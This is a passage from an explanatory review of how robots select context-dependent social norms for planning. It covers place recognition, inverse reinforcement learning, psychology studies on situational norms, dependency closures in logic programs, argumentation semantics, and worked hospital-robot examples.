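Suppose the robot has met a doctor in patients' rooms and treatment rooms, and a visitor in patients' rooms and the cafeteria. With C = 0.8, the first round of SimRank gives them a similarity of 0.8 ÷ (2 × 2) × 1 = 0.2, because one of the four pairs of places is identical. Sharing more places would make them more similar. But SimRank compares people by where the robot has met them, which is only loosely related to what they are allowed to do. A doctor may read a patient's chart and a visitor may not, however often both stand beside the same bed.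 SimRank also can't compare someone new who has no links.

Krishnamoorthy doesn't report how often the substitutions were right. Dennett's essay gives a reason for caution about stored examples in general. He finds that programs that rely on stereotyped situations do well as long as the world fits their stereotypes, but can't recover gracefully when it doesn't. People use stereotypes too, but can fall back on a deeper understanding. A language model might supply some of that understanding.

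### Recognising places with a real sensor

The robots described so far were given their facts. *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (Jackson, Li and colleagues, 2021) used data from a real sensor to switch norms. Its wheeled robot carries a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances in all directions and works in poor light. A recognition program divides the resulting cloud of points into small cubes. It has learned which cubes and features best identify a place, and it outputs a label such as "corridor", which the robot passes to its planner as a fact.

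The planner encodes a prohibition as a constraint on every step of the plan. If C is the context and x is the forbidden state or action, C and x must never be true at the same step. A solver then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and satisfies all the constraints.

In the test, a person tells the robot to report who is in the room. The robot has to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture and then report. In the corridor, the lab and the study room, the planner returns these three actions. In the washroom, where a privacy norm forbids pictures, it returns no plan and identifies the conflict between taking a picture and being in the washroom. A robot that checked only its next action would have made the noise, since no norm forbids that, before discovering that it couldn't take the picture.

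The planner in this system never removes an inactive norm. The washroom norm remains a constraint when the robot is in the corridor, but it has no effect there because the robot isn't in the washroom. For a handful of norms, this is simpler than maintaining separate modules, and no norm can go missing. However, the washroom norm's formula forbids being in the washroom when the robot has taken a picture, and it doesn't specify where the picture was taken. Read literally, it would also stop a robot from photographing the lab and then entering the washroom in the same plan.

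Jackson and colleagues recorded the sensor data beforehand to avoid gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the robot did not carry out its plans. People supplied the norm and the list of places. The test shows that a sensor can provide the context for a planner, at least when the context is a room. A laser scan of the room's shape would not reveal that a patient is asleep or that a conversation is private.

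### Learning activation from good behaviour

Instead of rating norms in a survey, people could show the robot how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning takes examples of good behaviour and works out which rewards would explain them, the reverse of ordinary planning, which works out the best behaviour from given rewards. The method of Guo and colleagues, whose simulated waiter appeared earlier, learns both a reward function for each norm and when that norm matters.

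It keeps the robot's own state s, such as its position, apart from the context c, such as which guests want a drink. A small neural network turns both into an activation score φ_k for each reward function k. The scores are never negative and add up to 1. In the learning equations, the probability that the expert chooses action a is proportional to

exp(β × Σ φ_k(s, c) × Q_k(s, a))

where Q_k is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect under reward function k if it takes action a now and acts in the best way for that function afterwards. A higher β means that the expert chooses the best action more consistently. Training raises the score of a reward function in contexts where the expert's action looks better than average by that function's values. If the expert keeps walking round guests with full glasses, the function that rewards approaching them loses weight in that context.

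By the cost formulas given earlier, keeping the context out of the state makes a round of planning up to |C|² ÷ |N| times as fast, where |C| is the number of contexts and |N| the number of reward functions. If each of five guests either wants something or doesn't, there are 2⁵ = 32 contexts. With one reward function per guest and one for the task, planning is up to 32² ÷ 6, or about 170, times as fast. With ten guests, it is up to about 95,000 times as fast.

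The party experiment used 500 examples, in which guests began to want something at random times. The waiter at first approached guests whether or not they wanted anything, but eventually matched the expert's behaviour. In a second task, a supply car follows a faster runner along a three-lane marathon course. When the runner is tired, she stops at a supply station for four time steps, and the car should reach her there. Otherwise it should keep away from the station. The car learned to help as often as the expert, and after a few hundred rounds of training it rarely got in the way.

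Guo and colleagues compared the new method with three established ones. With a single guest or supply station, all four methods learned to help every time, but two of the older ones did not learn to keep out of the runner's way. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the fastest of the older methods, took less time per round than the new method in these tests, although its running time grew exponentially and the new method's grew linearly. Guo and colleagues expect the new method to catch up when there are more guests or stations. With five guests, both methods served the party well, but with five supply stations the Bayesian method was worse than the new one at helping the runner.

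The expert in both tasks was a program, so the experiments show that the method can recover rules a program followed. People are less consistent, and two nurses may disagree about when a robot should interrupt.

Assuming that the robot's actions don't affect the context simplifies learning, because the probability of each context then doesn't depend on the rewards and scores that the program learns. The assumption also has an advantage when it is wrong. For example, the robot's noise might wake a patient, which would end the norm about sleeping patients, but a robot that doesn't expect its actions to change the context can't plan to wake the patient to escape the norm.

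### Can the robot add up separate scores?

The robot of Guo and colleagues can plan for a weighted mixture of all the rewards, but their learning equations instead compute the best action values for each reward function separately and add them up. Guo and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars on dividing up action values, *Q-decomposition for reinforcement learning agents*, as related work, but do not discuss whether the sum leads to the best action.

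In general, the robot does not find out which norms are active. Suppose two guests at opposite ends of a room want a drink, and the waiter has time to reach only one of them. Serving either guest is worth 10 points. The waiter can walk to the middle of the room and choose a guest from there, or it can go to a side table where both can help themselves, which is worth 6 points for each guest. Either way, the reward comes one step later, and the discount factor is 0.9.

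| Action | Value for guest A alone | Value for guest B alone | Sum | True joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the middle | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Go to the side table | 5.4 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

The sum favours the middle of the room because each column is calculated as if the waiter will go to that column's guest. It can't go to both, so the side table is better. Giving each guest a weight of one half would halve all the numbers, and the sum would still wrongly favour the middle. The attractors of Laroche and colleagues come from the same mistake.

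The sum of the separate values is never less than the true joint value, and equals it only if one way of acting is best for every reward function. The error is therefore small when a single norm dominates. The party task is close to this case, since the waiter always has to serve the nearest guest who wants something, so good results there are little evidence of good results when several norms matter equally.

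The hospital robot could avoid the error by adding the weighted rewards and then solving the combined MDP each time the context changes. This takes about a second for 1,000 states, which is fast enough when the robot enters a new ward but may be too slow when a child is running towards a fire.

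## Are only a few norms active at a time in human settings?

Planning with only the active norms saves a lot of computation if norms depend on context and only a few apply at once. The first condition can hold without the second. If every norm in a hospital applied in exactly one room, a robot would still have to consider fifteen norms at once in any room that had fifteen. Psychologists have good evidence that many norms depend on context, but the evidence on how many apply at once is much weaker.

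### Quiet in the library

A place can bring its norms to mind without anyone mentioning them. In *The Silence of the Library* (2003), Aarts and Dijksterhuis showed 50 students a picture of a library or an empty railway platform for 30 seconds. Everyone who saw the platform, and some of those who saw the library, also learned they would visit it afterwards. The students then decided as fast as possible whether strings of letters on a screen were real words. Four of the words were about silence, such as "quiet" and "whisper". In a second experiment, 69 students saw the same pictures and then read ten words aloud into a microphone.

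| Picture | Did the students expect to visit? | Average time to recognise words about silence | Average loudness of voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Yes | 524 milliseconds | 83.2 decibels |
| Library | No | 568 milliseconds | 84.6 decibels |
| Railway platform | Yes | 578 milliseconds | 84.5 decibels |

The picture of the library made a difference only to students who expected to go there. They recognised the words about silence roughly 50 milliseconds sooner and spoke about 1.4 decibels more quietly, which a listener would barely notice. How often they had been to the library in the past month didn't matter. A third experiment, with 42 students, used a picture of an exclusive restaurant and counted how often the students cleared away their crumbs when given a crumbly biscuit to eat. The picture's effect depended on how strongly a student associated such restaurants with good manners.

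People in these experiments seem to select norms by where they are going, much as a robot in a lift should look ahead to the corridor outside. But the students who lowered their voices were in a laboratory cubicle, where nobody required them to be quiet. The norm came to mind even though its conditions were not met, so this is not the kind of norm activation a planner needs.

The groups were also small, and several of the differences only just reached statistical significance. Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers (2003), in *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments*, ran two more library experiments to test whether the effect depends on a person's tendency to conform. Two of the three researchers had run the original study, so the follow-up was not an independent replication.

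### Litter in a car park

A norm can also apply without coming to mind. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish what most people do in a place from what most people approve of. They either cleaned the floor of a hospital car park or covered it with rubbish, left handbills on the windscreens of cars, and watched whether 139 returning drivers dropped them on the ground. On the way to the car, each driver passed a member of the team, who either dropped a handbill or walked by without dropping one.

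| What the driver saw | Drivers who littered, clean floor | Drivers who littered, dirty floor |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dropping a handbill | 6% | 54% |
| Someone walking by | 14% | 32% |

The state of the floor had a much larger effect when someone had just drawn attention to it. In a second study, 358 visitors to an amusement park received a handbill before walking down a path with between 0 and 16 handbills already on the ground. On a clean path, 18% of them littered, compared with 10% when there was one handbill on the ground and about 40% on the dirtiest paths. The theory's most surprising claim is that one piece of litter makes people tidier, but the drop in littering was not statistically significant by itself in either study. Aarts and Dijksterhuis describe a later experiment by the same team in a student mailroom, where people littered least when the room was spotless apart from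 a nearly finished piece of watermelon.

People disapproved of littering on dirty floors as well as clean ones. People can therefore have fewer norms in mind than apply to them. A robot that learned from these drivers when to activate the norm against littering would conclude that the norm does not apply in a dirty car park.

### Asking people for the norms of a place

A more direct method is to ask people what the norms are. Malle, Rosen and colleagues recruited 80 people online and showed each of them pictures of four scenes from a set of eight that included a library, a beach, a boardroom and a restaurant. Each participant answered the same question for all four scenes, either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here", and had up to 60 seconds per scene to type answers. On average, they listed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene, with fewer prohibitions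 than prescriptions.

The researchers then compared the ten most frequent answers for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene. In a similar comparison, Malle, Bello and Scheutz found that 95% of prescriptions were unique to one scene. This strongly supports sorting norms by context, at least for norms about what to do. Prohibitions overlapped far more. Only 37 of the 80 were unique to one scene, and one prohibition appeared in five of the eight scenes.

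Lists of this kind probably make the overlap look smaller than it is, because people type what is distinctive about a place and stop after a minute. Few would think to write "do not hit anyone" under a picture of a library. A second study by Malle, Rosen and colleagues confirms this. They showed 100 people four scenes, each with 14 possible norms, seven from that scene's list and seven from the lists for other scenes. Participants accepted more than 90% of the scene's own prescriptions, but also about half of those from other scenes. They accepted roughly three-quarters of the prohibitions, with little difference between the scene's own and those from other scenes.

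The average participant accepted about 10 of the 14 norms for a scene, whether the question was about prescriptions or prohibitions, compared with the 4 to 7 that people listed unprompted. Those ten norms may not all constrain a person at the same moment. Someone at the beach, for example, puts on sunscreen once and then does other things. But if ten norms did apply together, the published modular method would prepare a module for every combination of them, or 1,023 modules for a single scene.

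Malle, Rosen and colleagues propose avoiding these combinations by having the robot store one set of norms for each context and build one MDP from the whole set. A room with ten norms would then need only one model. The total number of models would depend on how finely the robot divides its contexts. If it distinguished 12 kinds of place, three categories of who is present, day from night, and emergencies from normal conditions, it would need 12 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 models. That number is easily manageable, although each further yes-or-no feature could double it. The researchers have not yet tested the complete design.

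People also disagree about how strict a norm is. Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest representing this with a confidence interval on a scale where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. If some nurses insist that the robot knock and others don't care, knocking might get an interval from 0.5 to 0.9. A robot that activates only norms whose whole interval lies above 0.6 would leave out knocking. A more cautious robot would activate any norm whose interval reaches above 0.6, so it would have to plan with more norms when it was less certain.

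### Dilemmas for a household robot

The studies with pictures were about people, and a community may expect different things of a robot. Li, Milani and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots’ Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019), surveyed 301 people in the United States and 435 in China about a robot in the home. The survey had 15 scenarios and drew on ten general norms, such as safety, privacy, honesty and efficiency. Participants rated each of the robot's possible actions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The details varied at random, so one person might read about a mild food allergy and another about a severe one.

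In one scenario, a fire breaks out or a pipe bursts while the robot's owner is in the bathroom. In another, the robot overhears that a dinner guest may be allergic to the food.

| Action | Average rating, United States | Average rating, China |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency: enter the bathroom at once | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| Emergency: knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Allergy: interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
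| Allergy: do nothing, out of good manners | 1.66 | 4.21 |

Both actions in the bathroom scenario scored above 4, the middle of the scale, in both countries. People apparently saw safety and privacy as relevant together, although the averages could also reflect a split between participants who each cared about only one. Support for entering at once was higher for a fire than for a burst pipe. At the dinner, table manners mattered somewhat to the Chinese participants and almost not at all to the Americans. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to less concern about food allergies in Asia. Which norms bear on a situation, and how many, can therefore differ between communities.

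The context tree that Krishnamoorthy trained on this survey tests for danger first, because danger changes the norms' priorities more than any of the other 10 features does. But danger doesn't necessarily reduce the number of active norms. In the bathroom scenario, people still gave privacy considerable weight during an emergency, so a robot that switched the privacy norm off would ignore something they cared about.

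The survey can't show how many norms usually overlap, because its designers wrote each scenario as a conflict between two or three norms, a simplification they acknowledge. The scenarios are good evidence that such overlaps can occur. For example, in the six scenarios the paper reports in detail, safety occurs together with consideration, privacy, accommodation and compliance with social rules. The scenarios provide no evidence that larger overlaps are rare.

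### Counting norms over a working day

None of these studies followed a person or a robot through a day and counted the norms that applied at each moment. Krishnamoorthy writes that norms are "often sparse in the state-space", but gives no count and leaves the question of which norms become active together to future work.

The hospital robot could supply the missing figures by recording its active set once a second. An eight-hour shift would produce 28,800 records, many of them identical. The size of the largest set would be the overlap order for that shift, and the number of different sets would be the number of modules the robot had used. A single shift would miss rare combinations, such as a fire during a ward round, so the hospital would need records from many shifts and some staged emergencies.

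The average number of active norms would be a poor guide to how much computation planning takes. Suppose nine places in the hospital each have one norm and the patient's room has eight that can apply together. The average is 1.7 norms per place, but the overlap order is 8, and the room alone could need 255 modules. Malle, Bello and Scheutz think this kind of clustering is likely. They expect each norm to be linked to only a few others, with tight clusters for particular contexts, although they stress that little is known about how people organise norms. If their expectation is right, most pairs of norms never apply together, and the amount of computation depends on the few places with large clusters.

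The number of active norms also depends on how broadly an engineer words them. "Show respect" is one norm that applies almost everywhere. It could be replaced with twenty specific norms about knocking, greeting and lowering one's voice, of which only two or three would apply at once. A robot with the ten general norms of Li and colleagues might have most of them active most of the time. A robot with hundreds of specific norms might behave in much the same way with only a few active at each step.

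### Norms that hold almost everywhere

Some norms apply in every context. The robot must not injure people in the corridor, in the lift or in a patient's room, so this norm overlaps with every other norm it has. Prohibitions are the main difficulty here, as the studies of scenes suggest. Malle, Bello and Scheutz warn that comparing every possible plan with all prohibitions could lead to a "computational explosion". They suggest that the robot first check its goal against the prescriptions for its context, and ask a person if it finds no match. This check would stop a delivery robot from taking on strange errands, but not from running over someone's foot during a legitimate delivery.

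Suppose that three of the hospital's 20 norms hold everywhere and that at most two of the other 17 can be active together, so the overlap order is 5. The 17 ordinary norms need 154 modules, counting the one for no active norms. The published algorithm also builds a version of each module for every combination of the three permanent norms, which multiplies the total by 8, to 1,232. Seven-eighths of these modules are unnecessary, because all three permanent norms apply in every situation.

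An engineer can avoid the waste by adding the penalties for the three permanent norms to the task MDP before building any modules. All 154 modules then include them. For norms that only add penalties, this takes almost no extra computation, and the overlap order of the remaining norms is 2 again.

The solution works less well for norms that hold nearly everywhere but have exceptions, such as honesty. When Li and colleagues asked how a robot should judge someone's outfit, the Chinese participants preferred a tactful remark to an honest one, by 5.14 to 4.69, while the Americans preferred honesty, by 5.40 to 3.94. If the engineer builds honesty into the task MDP, every module penalises the tactful answer, even in situations that call for tact. The engineer has to keep such a norm separate or add the exception to the model, and the norm then overlaps with a large share of the others.

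Even the norm against injury may need an extra feature in the model as well as a penalty. The planner can easily penalise a collision if its states record where people are. But if the robot leaves a cable across the corridor and drives on, someone may trip over it an hour later. To account for that, the model needs a feature that records whether the cable is still there. Since the norm is always active, all 154 modules need this feature, which can double each module's size.

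## What goes wrong when inactive norms are left out?

A robot's selection of norms is complete if it includes every norm relevant to the decision. Selecting only the norms that are currently active does not guarantee completeness, because a norm can be inactive, or look inactive to the robot, and still affect what the robot should do next.

### Norms that the robot misses or drops

A nurse is washing a patient behind a curtain, but the robot's laser scanner detects only a flat surface. The privacy norm's condition is met, but the robot has no fact that would activate the norm, so the robot plans to drive in. A better planner would not help, because it would be working from the same wrong facts.

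The robot can also perceive everything correctly but decide too early. In the pharmacy, it can attach a trailer to carry supplies for two wards in one trip. The hospital bans trailers in the children's ward, seven steps away, but the ban is inactive in the pharmacy, so the robot attaches the trailer and has to turn back at the ward entrance. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues have their robot examine the most promising next states, but looking one step ahead would not reveal the ban when the robot chooses the trailer.

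Other norms still apply after the robot leaves the place that triggered them. Suppose the robot must disinfect its wheels within 10 minutes of visiting an isolation room. If an engineer has made this norm active only inside the room, it stops applying as soon as the robot drives out, and the robot carries the infection into the next ward.

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, avoid this mistake by tying norms to actions and times. Each norm consists of its type (obligation or prohibition), the action that activates it, the action it requires or forbids, and a time limit. If the activating action starts at time t and lasts d, the norm is in force from t + d until the limit runs out. A visit to the isolation room that starts at minute 3 and takes 4 minutes therefore creates a duty from minute 7 to minute 17, wherever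 the robot is.

The main example is an agent that advises rescue workers after an earthquake. Once the workers have built a shelter, they must not stop distributing water for 3 time units. Once they have detected contamination, they must stop the water within 2 time units. If they finish a shelter at time 10, they must not stop the water before time 13. If they also detect contamination at time 10, they must stop the water by time 12, so they cannot obey both norms. If they detect it at time 12 instead, they have until time 14 and can obey both norms by waiting until then to stop the water. Neither norm is active when the agent recommends building the shelter, so it can foresee the conflict only by considering norms that may become active later.

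### Norms that the robot's own actions create

Building the shelter creates one of the two conflicting norms. A hospital robot can also create a conflicting norm through its own action. Suppose it is carrying medication due on a ward in 15 minutes. The delivery is worth 10 points, with a penalty of 8 for lateness. A nurse offers it a blood specimen for the laboratory, which would earn another 4 points. Accepting the specimen creates a duty to reach the laboratory within 10 minutes, with a penalty of 6. The ward and the laboratory are in opposite directions, and the robot can meet only one deadline.

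| Plan | Points for deliveries | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the specimen | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Accept it and reach the laboratory late | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Accept it and reach the ward late | 14 | 8 | 6 |

The robot should decline. But when the offer is made, only the medication deadline is active, so a planner that uses only active norms predicts 14 points for accepting and 10 for declining. The learning method of Guo and colleagues would not prevent this error either, because it assumes that the robot's actions do not affect the context.

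To choose well between plans, the robot has to compare the norms that each would trigger. Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2011), in *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, designed an agent that does this. Its knowledge base contains rules that add or remove norms when the agent performs certain actions or when other norms are in force. For each action in a plan, the program considers every combination of applicable norms that the agent could obey and rejects the contradictory ones. It weighs the gains from compliance against the losses from violation and from performing the action itself, then applies the rules to determine which norms will be in force at the next step. It keeps extending the most promising sequence of actions until it finds the best complete plan.

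The test was a simulated bomb-clearing task on a grid, with ten such rules. One forbids the agent from setting off an explosion within one tile of itself, so each move lifts the old prohibition and creates a new one around the agent's new position. If every neighbouring tile contains a dangerous bomb, an agent that insists on full compliance never moves, because another rule forbids stepping onto a dangerous bomb. An agent that weighs its norms steps onto one and loses 1 point, then gains 10 by blowing up the bomb on the opposite side of its starting tile, which is now two tiles away.

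This was almost the only kind of situation in which weighing norms led to a different action, and the improvement in randomly generated worlds was small. Both agents took about 13 seconds to choose an action, because the program evaluated every possible way of carrying out the plan. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case time is exponential. The program can save time by discarding plans that look much worse than the best one found so far, but it may then lose the best plan, especially if that plan begins with a penalty and gains more later, like stepping onto the bomb. The method also assumes that the outcome of each action is certain, which is not true for a robot in a busy corridor.

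### Why is a missing exception worse than a gap?

When the robot leaves out an ordinary norm, it lacks a reason that it should have had. When it leaves out an exception, it can reach the opposite of the right conclusion. The following rules show the difference:

| Rule | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay out | The robot is at the door, staff are washing the patient, and no rule requires the robot to enter |
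| 2 | Enter | The robot is at the door and there is an emergency |
| 3 | There is an emergency | The patient's alarm is ringing and there is no alarm test |
| 4 | There is an alarm test | The ward's log lists a test |
| 5 | Speak softly | It is night |
| 6 | Announce yourself | The robot is carrying medication |

In both cases, the robot is at the door, a nurse is washing the patient, and the alarm is ringing. The alarm is real in one case, and the log lists a test in the other. The table shows what the robot concludes about the door when one rule is missing.

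| Rules in use | Real alarm | Alarm test |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Enter | Stay out |
| All except rule 1 | Enter | No conclusion |
| All except rule 2 | Stay out (wrong) | Stay out |
| All except rule 3 | Stay out (wrong) | Stay out |
| All except rule 4 | Enter | Enter (wrong) |

Without rule 1, a cautious robot can notice that it has no conclusion and ask the nurse. A robot that only adds up rewards and penalties would go in, so the gap can still cause harm. Without rule 2, however, the robot has a definite answer and no sign that anything is wrong. If "do not enter" is active and "enter in an emergency" is missing, the robot waits outside while the patient may be dying.

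This happens because a logic program treats a statement as false if no rule's conclusion matches it. *Knowledge Representation with Logic Programs* (Brewka and Dix, 1996) describes this principle as common to all the usual interpretations of such programs. Without rule 2, no rule can conclude "enter", so the program treats the robot as not required to enter, which meets the last condition of rule 1.

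Permissions have the same effect on an agent that counts violations. Oren and colleagues treat a permission as an exception with no meaning of its own. In one of their examples, the agent must clear an area at a position X below 30, but a permission extends the limit to 40. A program that left out the permission would count clearing the area at X = 35 as a violation.

### Which norms belong together?

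The robot can avoid these wrong conclusions by selecting every rule on which its answer depends, directly or through other rules. This collection is the dependency closure of the question. To decide whether to stay out, a program builds it as follows:

1. It looks for rules that conclude "stay out" and finds rule 1.
2. Rule 1 refers to a requirement to enter, so the program adds rule 2.
3. Rule 2 refers to an emergency, so it adds rule 3.
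4. Rule 3 refers to an alarm test, so it adds rule 4.
5. Rule 4 refers only to an entry in the log, which the robot can look up, so the program stops.

The closure contains rules 1 to 4. The robot can ignore the rules about speaking softly and announcing itself, no matter how many similar rules the hospital adds. The program needs to follow each reference only once, so its running time is proportional to the total length of the rules. The engineer can also compute the closures before the robot starts work.

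The emergency norm belongs to the closure even when the alarm is silent and the norm is inactive. The robot doesn't have to act on the norm then, but it must test the norm's conditions before relying on the conclusion that it should stay out. The closure also lists the facts the robot needs to check: its own position, what the staff are doing, the alarm and the log.

Vladimir Lifschitz and Hudson Turner proved in 1994 that some programs can be solved in two stages. They call a set of statements a splitting set if, whenever it contains the conclusion of a rule, it also contains all of that rule's conditions. The statements about the alarm, the log, the test and the emergency form a splitting set here. Rules 3 and 4, whose conclusions are in the set, make up the bottom of the program, and the other rules make up the top. A solver evaluates the bottom by itself, then uses the results to simplify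 the top (Ben-Eliyahu-Zohary, 2021, *How to Split a Logic Program*). If the alarm is real, rule 2 becomes "enter if you are at the door".

Splitting does not always help. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2015), in *Splitting a Logic Program Revisited*, point out that many programs have only two splitting sets, the empty set and the set of all statements. This happens, for example, when every norm has an exception that refers to another norm and the references form a circle. Ji and colleagues extend the method so that a program can be split at any set of statements, but this may require adding new statements. Even with an ordinary split, the robot cannot safely ignore the top, because some solutions of the bottom may have no matching solution in the top.

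### When do the other norms make no difference?

Whether the dependency closure is enough depends on the semantics, the definition of what follows from a set of rules. Jürgen Dix gave the name "relevance" to the property that the robot needs:

conclusion about L from all the rules = conclusion about L from the rules in L's closure

for every set of rules and every statement L. *Each normal logic program has a 2-valued Minimal Hypotheses semantics* (2011) describes the practical advantage: with a relevant semantics, a program can answer a question from the relevant rules alone, and otherwise it has to consider all of them.

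The well-founded semantics, which labels each statement true, false or undefined, has this property. Marple and Gupta (2014) explain in *Dynamic Consistency Checking in Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* that the stable semantics, the basis of answer set programming, lacks it. A stable solution makes every statement either true or false, and a set of rules can have several stable solutions or none.

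Suppose the robot is carrying clean laundry and has four rules about lifts:

- Take lift A if you are not taking lift B.
- Take lift B if you are not taking lift A.
- If you take lift B, you will pass through the waste corridor.
- Never pass through the waste corridor with clean laundry.

The closure of "take lift A" contains only the first two rules, which allow either lift. All four rules together allow only lift A. The decisive rule is outside the closure and doesn't mention lifts. Under the well-founded semantics, the choice of lift is undefined with or without the last two rules. Relevance holds, but the semantics doesn't determine which lift the robot should take.

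A mistake in an unrelated rule can do more damage. Marple and Gupta give the example of a rule that makes p true if p is not true. Suppose that, through a typing error, the laundry rules include "the bin is full if the bin is not full". If the bin is not full, the rule makes it full. But if the bin is full, the rule no longer applies, and no other rule supports that conclusion. The whole program therefore has no stable solution, and the robot gets no answer about the patient's door either.

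Marple and Gupta address this by selecting constraints in groups. Their program groups each constraint with all the statements that constraint depends on, then merges groups that share a statement. If a question involves a statement in a group, the program enforces all of that group's constraints. A question about lifts would therefore bring in the rule about the waste corridor, but a question about the door would not, and the faulty laundry rule would not affect its answer. They prove that if the full set of rules has at least one stable solution, every answer obtained this way is part of one.

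The saving can be considerable, since one chess puzzle in the paper otherwise requires 25,100 checks for every question. The saving would be smaller for a robot whose constraints all mention its location, because the groups would then merge into one.

Argumentation theory has a property similar to relevance. It represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. At the patient's door, "the alarm is only a test" attacks "the alarm is ringing, so enter", which attacks "staff are washing the patient, so stay out". No outside argument attacks any of these three, so they form an unattacked set. *On principle-based evaluation of extension-based argumentation semantics* (Baroni and Giacomin, 2007) introduced the principle of directionality, which requires that the acceptable choices within an unattacked set stay the same whether or not the reasoner considers the arguments outside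 it.

The grounded semantics satisfies this principle. It accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats the process with those that remain. Here it accepts the argument about the test and therefore rejects the argument about the alarm, so the robot stays out. If the robot left out the argument about the test, it would accept the argument about the alarm and go in. The three arguments are therefore enough for a correct answer, but the first two alone are not.

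The stable semantics for arguments fails here too, as van der Torre and Vesic (2017) explain in *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics*. It accepts a set of arguments only if they don't attack each other and together attack every argument outside the set. Suppose a notice in the laundry reads "Ignore all laundry notices". An argument based on this notice attacks itself, so no acceptable set can contain it. If no other argument attacks it, no acceptable set exists. The robot is then left without an answer about the patient's door, even though the notice is unrelated to the door.

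### Norms that change the value of a plan

These results cover what the robot should conclude from the facts at one moment. When the robot plans, the norms it leaves out must also make no difference to the later states that matter to its choice. Checking this seems to require planning with all the norms, which is the computation that leaving some out was meant to avoid.

There is a cheaper test if the omitted norms can only add penalties. The robot plans with the norms it has selected, then traces every state to which that one plan could lead and tests the full norm set there. If the plan would violate any omitted norm, the robot adds the norm and plans again. If not, the plan is the best one for the full norm set as well. For any plan π,

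score of π with all norms ≤ score of π with selected norms ≤ score of the chosen plan

The left-hand inequality holds because adding penalties never raises a score, and the right-hand one holds because the chosen plan is the best for the selected norms. The chosen plan has the same score under both sets of norms, so no other plan can score higher.

Suppose that for the pharmacy robot, one trip with the trailer is worth 12 points and two trips without it are worth 9. The robot first plans to use the trailer, follows this plan to the children's ward and finds the ban there, which carries a penalty of 5. The trailer trip is now worth only 7 points, so the robot chooses two trips without it. This plan breaks no omitted norm, so the robot can stop replanning. It has examined all its norms but planned with only one more than before.

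The test can fail when the robot leaves out an exception, because a plan may then look worse than it is. The robot might reject a fast route for breaking the speed limit and stop tracing it before finding that an emergency lifts the limit. It therefore has to load each norm together with all the norms it depends on, directly or indirectly (its dependency closure). The test also misses any norm whose conditions the robot fails to perceive.

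### Too few norms or too many?

A norm that only adds penalties takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to leave it out. The choice is harder for norms that need a memory.

Suppose the robot makes a new plan for each delivery. Planning takes 1 second without any memory and twice as long for each norm with a two-valued memory. Each second of waiting costs the hospital 0.01 points. The robot tracks the norms most likely to matter first, so the chance of missing an important one falls as it tracks more. With invented figures for that chance, the expected costs per delivery are:

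| Norms tracked | Planning time | Cost of waiting | Chance that a missing norm matters | Total cost if a violation costs 20 points | Total cost if a violation costs 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 seconds | 0.08 | 10% | 2.08 | 200.08 |
| 5 | 32 seconds | 0.32 | 3% | 0.92 | 60.32 |
| 7 | 128 seconds | 1.28 | 1% | 1.48 | 21.28 |
| 10 | 17 minutes | 10.24 | 0.1% | 10.26 | 12.24 |

The best limit on the number of active norms depends on how serious a violation is. If the penalty for a violation is 20 points, as it might be for a breach of privacy, five norms is the best of these choices. If the penalty is 2,000 points, as it might be for an injury, the robot should track ten, even though planning then takes 17 minutes.

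### Safeguards

**Looking several steps ahead.** The robot can include every norm that might become active within the next h steps. If the largest total penalty in one step is p and the discount factor is γ, the penalties after that point can amount to no more than

γʰ × p ÷ (1 − γ)

With a penalty of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, this limit is 18 points when the robot looks one step ahead, about 7 for ten steps and about 0.2 for 44 steps. The limit is a worst case, because it assumes a violation at every later step. Still, looking one step ahead gives little protection when a delivery is worth only 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would have to look about 690 steps ahead to bring the limit down to 0.2. In a building with 1,000 task states, it might as well include the norms of every place it can reach.

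**Activating more norms when the facts are uncertain.** Suppose the curtain around a bed is closed, and the robot estimates a 30% chance that a nurse is washing the patient. As in the earlier example, the delivery is worth 10 points, intruding loses 20, and leaving the medicine at the nurses' station is worth 4. A robot that activates the privacy norm only when its condition is more likely than not would leave it inactive here and calculate 10 points for going in. The correct expected value is 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4.

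The robot could also knock and wait one step for an answer. If nobody is washing the patient, it goes in, and otherwise it uses the nurses' station. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth

0.7 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 4 = 7.38

With these numbers, knocking is better whenever the chance of intruding is above about 7%, so the robot should consider the privacy norm long before it is sure the norm applies. If it loses sight of the nurse, it should also keep the norm active until it has evidence that she has finished.

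The robot needs to apply the same caution to exceptions. If a faint suspicion activates the privacy norm but only certainty activates the emergency norm, the robot will stay outside too often. A distant sound that might be an alarm is a reason to check for an emergency.

Norms against severe harm should stay active all the time, because the robot might fail to perceive a cue that would activate them. The engineer can build them into the task model, along with the norms that hold everywhere. When choosing which norms to build in, the engineer should consider how bad a violation would be as well as how often the norm applies, because a norm that matters on one delivery in a thousand can still prevent a death.

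These norms have to keep their exceptions. If the engineer built in rule 1 without rules 2 to 4, the robot could never enter while staff were washing a patient. This would protect privacy on nearly every visit, but it would also keep the robot outside when the patient's heart stopped.

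## What happens as norms and surroundings change over the years?

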